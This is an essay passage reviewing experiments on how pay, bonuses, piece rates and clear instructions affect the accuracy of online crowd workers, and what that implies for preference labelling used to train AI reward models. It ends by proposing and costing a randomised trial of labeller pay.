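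A second task gave stronger evidence. Workers judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. The researchers randomly assigned 800 people to four pay groups and sent each person a link to one version of the job, so nobody could choose a better-paid one. A flat $1.50 produced more correct answers than a flat 50 cents (p = 0.030). Offering 50 cents plus a dollar for getting 80% right beat every flat payment (p < 0.005), including the flat $1.50, which cost more.

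Both experiments support the prediction that pay tied to a signal of quality raises care. Ho and colleagues also compared several standards for earning the $1 bonus, using 585 proofreaders. Requiring them to find 25% of the typos that others found raised the average number found by 1.1 (p = 0.082), and requiring 75% raised it by 1.2 (p = 0.049). Requiring all of them produced no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up.

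The wording of the bonus threshold mattered more than the number of typos it required. Each article had 20 planted typos, so "25% of the typos found by other workers" meant about five. Yet workers given that threshold found 1.9 more typos than workers who had to find "at least 5" (p < 0.001). Together with the 1.1-typo gain above, this implies that the "at least 5" group did slightly worse than workers with no bonus. A low, exact target may have shown them how little was enough, much as the promise to pay for one typo did.

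A buyer could therefore set a standard relative to other workers, or to answers that workers can't see. The theory of bonus contracts predicts that labellers will stop just above the threshold, and this kind of standard makes that harder. But workers have to trust the buyer to apply a hidden standard fairly, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues already doubted that buyers would pay promised bonuses.

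The size of the bonus matters up to a point. In a comparison of 451 proofreaders, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, but across all the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found (p = 0.002). Most of the gain came before the bonus reached a dollar. Yin and colleagues tested bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents, with 100 workers in each group, on two tasks that each paid one cent: clicking buttons quickly and finding five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus made no significant difference on either task (p-values from 0.15 to 0.82).

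These results are compatible. The smallest bonus in the second study was four times the base pay, so people who were offered it may have been working as hard as they were willing to. The study had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses worked at all.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes, some offering money and others social encouragement, on a task analysing the content of a website. Most made little difference to accuracy. Ho and colleagues suspect that the bonuses were too small, at three cents on top of 30 cents.

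Two of the fourteen schemes, a version of Prelec's truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, produced better answers. Both made pay depend on what other workers said, so this is the most direct experimental support for paying people by comparison. The support is limited, because testing fourteen schemes at the usual 5% significance level gives about an even chance that at least one will look effective by luck. Both schemes also prompt people to think about what others would answer, which might help without any money. The experiment also could not show what happens after workers have had months to find a shortcut.

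### Can more effort produce a better answer?

Bonuses failed on two of the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried. In the handwriting task, workers copied out two handwritten passages. In the speech task, they transcribed ten short clips of people with heavy accents. The researchers compared the effect of the bonus with the relationship between time and quality among workers who had no bonus:

| Task | Workers | Each extra minute went with | Effect of a $1 bonus |
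|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing images | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers | More correct answers than any flat payment |
| Copying handwriting | 220 | No clear change | No clear change from 95% accuracy |
| Transcribing speech | 400 | No clear change | No clear change from 75% accuracy |

The handwriting was mostly easy to read, so there was little room to improve. On the harder of the two passages, the bonus may have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5% (p = 0.055). The accented speech was difficult, but trying harder didn't seem to help people understand it. Bonuses of the same size didn't improve accuracy on the speech, whether workers had to get 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right to earn them.

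Preference labelling probably includes all of these cases. Checking the history of the word "gaol" is like proofreading, because a labeller who spends longer will find more mistakes. Choosing between a correct answer and gibberish is like reading clear handwriting. A labeller who doesn't know a safe drug dose and can't look it up is like the workers who couldn't understand the accents. A single bonus for the whole batch would affect these items very differently.

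Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work. A label buyer could do this, measuring quality with expert checks or repeated items. Even if slower workers do better, paying others to slow down might not improve their work, because conscientious people may both take longer and make fewer mistakes.

### Clear rules or a bonus?

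A buyer can also spend money on better instructions. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested both pay and instructions on 307 people recruited through Prolific. Each person marked whether the building entrances in the same 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair.

The researchers randomly gave people one of three sets of instructions. The vaguest said only that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. The clearest ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required ramps to have a handrail. The third set had similar rules but left out some details. Everyone received base pay of £4.50, and half could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

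| Comparison | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Clear rules raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points (14%) over vague instructions, and the bonus raised it by 1.9 points. Laux and colleagues call the bonus effect a 3% increase, although their rounded figures give 2.4%. With about 150 people in each half and the variation they report, chance alone would typically move the gap by about one point. The bonus effect was statistically significant in their simpler analysis, but not after they allowed for how difficult and helpful people had found the task.

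People with a bonus spent 27% longer on each image, so the bonus does seem to have increased effort, but their answers didn't improve much. The bonus also gave them less reason to improve than its size suggests. Someone who gets 78% of images right has about a 62% chance of the bonus, and raising their accuracy to 80% would increase that chance to about 68%, which is worth only 18p to them on average. For the buyer, the bonus costs about £2 a person and adds 1.9 correct answers, or roughly £1 for each extra correct image.

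It is unclear how large the bonus seemed to participants. The paper lists £4.50 as the base pay for the whole study, which took less than five minutes on average, but the instructions for the bonus group listed it as an hourly rate. The bonus was therefore either two-thirds of the base pay or more than eight times the base pay.

The group with both clear rules and a bonus did best, getting 86.7% right. Among people with clear rules, the bonus raised accuracy by about two percentage points, much the same as the average gain across all the instructions. So although the bonus had a statistically significant effect only in that group, this doesn't show that bonuses need clear rules to work.

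The comparison also favours the rules, because the researchers used them to decide which answers were right. A ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier, which people given the vague instructions couldn't have known. Most of the rules' benefit came from entrances with barriers, where accuracy rose from 60% to 76%. Some of that increase must have come from knowing the marking scheme rather than from taking more care.

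For many safety labels, the developer wants labellers to know the marking scheme. If the developer's policy classes instructions for picking locks as harmless, a labeller needs to be told that, and a bonus won't help them guess it. Rules are less suitable for questions such as which poem is better, because they would replace the labellers' preferences with the developer's. Laux and colleagues also warn against rules where differences of opinion are valuable or where experts should use their own judgement.

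### Paying for speed

Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that piece rates will reduce care when the buyer measures only output. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 2,700 Mechanical Turk workers, who typed out fragments of an old Latin text for ten minutes. Everyone received $2, and some also got one or five cents for every fragment they submitted, whether or not it was accurate.

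Without a piece rate, people submitted 22.2 fragments on average. Each of the two piece rates raised this by about 1.4 fragments, or 6% (p < 0.001). The piece rates did not lower quality, as the error rate stayed at about 1.8%. The workers who submitted the most fragments tended to make slightly fewer errors.

Copying text is a weak test of the theory, however, because a typist has to look at the words to copy them and saves little time by typing carelessly. A labeller can choose between two answers without reading either. The researchers also accepted only workers with at least 500 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, who had probably already formed careful habits.

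Fest and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Chinese factory workers by Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka that strongly supports the theory. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the employer can observe quality at all. If they are right, the factory is the closer comparison for preference labels that nobody checks.

In a second experiment, Mason and Watts compared piece rates with quotas, which pay for completing a set amount of work. Quotas produced better work for less money. A label buyer could pay for each finished batch instead of each comparison, but would still need to check the work because labellers can finish a batch by clicking at random.

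### Fairness, pride and past pay

Some of these results fit other explanations of effort better than contract theory. One such explanation is that people hold back when they think their pay is unfair. In the study by Auer and colleagues, better-paid workers rated their pay as fairer and felt freer to choose whether to take part, but they didn't report trying harder or pass more attention checks.

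People may also judge fair pay by what they are offered. When Mason and Watts asked workers what the task should have paid, everyone tended to name more than they had received, and those paid more named higher amounts. If any rate soon seems a little low, raising it for everyone won't create much goodwill.

Changing someone's pay partway through has a clearer effect. Yin and colleagues gave each worker two spot-the-difference puzzles, sometimes with a different bonus for the second. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents found an average of 0.30 more of the five differences in the second puzzle than workers offered 4 cents for both (p < 0.05). Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents found 0.62 fewer than workers offered 4 cents for both (p < 0.001).

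Standard contract theory doesn't easily explain the last comparison, because both groups had the same 4-cent bonus for the second puzzle. The researchers suggest that workers used the first bonus as an anchor for judging the second. They removed people who couldn't say afterwards whether their bonus had changed, so the effect is probably smaller among workers who are less aware of their rates. Someone like Katya, who lost $8 an hour between two similar projects, would presumably notice. A vendor that cuts its rates may therefore get less careful work than one that always paid the lower rate.

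Money might also weaken people's other reasons to do good work. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students offered a tiny bonus answered IQ questions less well than students offered none. The online experiments show little sign of this effect. A five-cent bonus didn't noticeably harm proofreading, and paying one cent a fragment increased how much people typed as much as paying five cents did.

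Fest and colleagues praised some workers, saying they were happy to have them and impressed by their approval ratings. These workers submitted 5% fewer fragments than workers who saw no message (p = 0.006) and were no more accurate. Asking workers to aim for 25 fragments had no significant effect on average.

The same researchers tested whether people typed carefully because they feared rejection. They told another 400 workers that they would pay for every fragment without checking for errors and approve everyone automatically. Speed and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers think these workers may have taken pride in doing a decent job.

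This seems to contradict the proofreading experiment, where people found fewer typos because they were promised that almost any work would be accepted. One difference is that the proofreaders could leave as soon as they had done enough, while the typists' task lasted ten minutes however carefully they worked. Hourly-paid labellers are more like the typists, since rushing through a comparison doesn't end their shift sooner. This is a reason to expect them to take some care even without checks, at least if they have enough time for each task.

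Beliefs about rejection don't fully explain the proofreading results either. The reported differences imply that, even among workers who were told that one typo was enough, those paid the extra dollar found about 1.5 more typos. Some may not have believed the promise, or they may have wanted to give something back for the money. In the image task, a surprise dollar worked about as well as one announced in advance, which is evidence against gratitude for an unexpected gift as the explanation. An earlier experiment by Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra did find such an effect, but it used three-hour jobs on another website, while the image task took about nine minutes.

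### From pay to a reward model

None of these experiments used preference labels or trained a reward model. A search of the preprint site arXiv for work since January 2025 found no trial that varied labellers' pay and then compared the reward models trained on their labels. The closest match, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, gave all participants the same pay offer. A single search can miss papers, and developers may have run unpublished trials.

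Researchers favour tasks with right answers because they need to score the work. They can count exactly how many planted typos a worker finds, but they can't count good choices between two poems that way. Yin and colleagues note that buyers don't use performance pay for some online work because its quality is subjective or too expensive to verify. The evidence on bonuses therefore comes mainly from work for which bonuses are easiest to design.

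Researchers who pay for harder judgements seldom study the pay itself. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. Most researchers set the base pay by rule of thumb and didn't explain how they had chosen it.

A finished model shows little about any one labeller's work, but two studies have examined how other differences in labelling affected what a model learned.

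In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same labellers judged three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. Their labels improved an existing reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes on what mattered in each comparison. That 0.7-point difference is only slightly larger than the differences of up to 0.6 points between reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment. Like the study of building entrances, the result suggests that better information can help people who are already willing to work.

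*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in a simple grid-based game. The researchers taught some people to compare two stretches of play by how far each fell short of the best possible decisions. A reward function learned from these people's choices led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from an untrained group's choices. The researchers knew the game's true rewards, so they could check what the computer had learned, but developers have no known true rewards to check a chatbot against.

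The effect of pay on a reward model is probably small enough to miss. If a bonus raised labellers' care level from 0.8 to 0.9, Afsharrad and colleagues' results with random labels imply that accuracy would rise by only about 1.6 points. Researchers who trained only one reward model per pay group could easily mistake ordinary variation between models for an effect of pay, or dismiss a real effect as ordinary variation.

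A better trial would offer everyone the job on the same terms, then randomly assign labellers to flat pay, higher flat pay, or a bonus with the same average cost as the higher flat pay. It would train several reward models per group, each on labels from different people. It should also test the models on pairs where the shorter answer is better, in case the bonus teaches labellers a shortcut. Five models per group, with 10,000 labels per model, would require 150,000 labels. At 30 to 70 cents each, the labels would cost $45,000 to $105,000, which is little for a large developer but a lot for most academic researchers.
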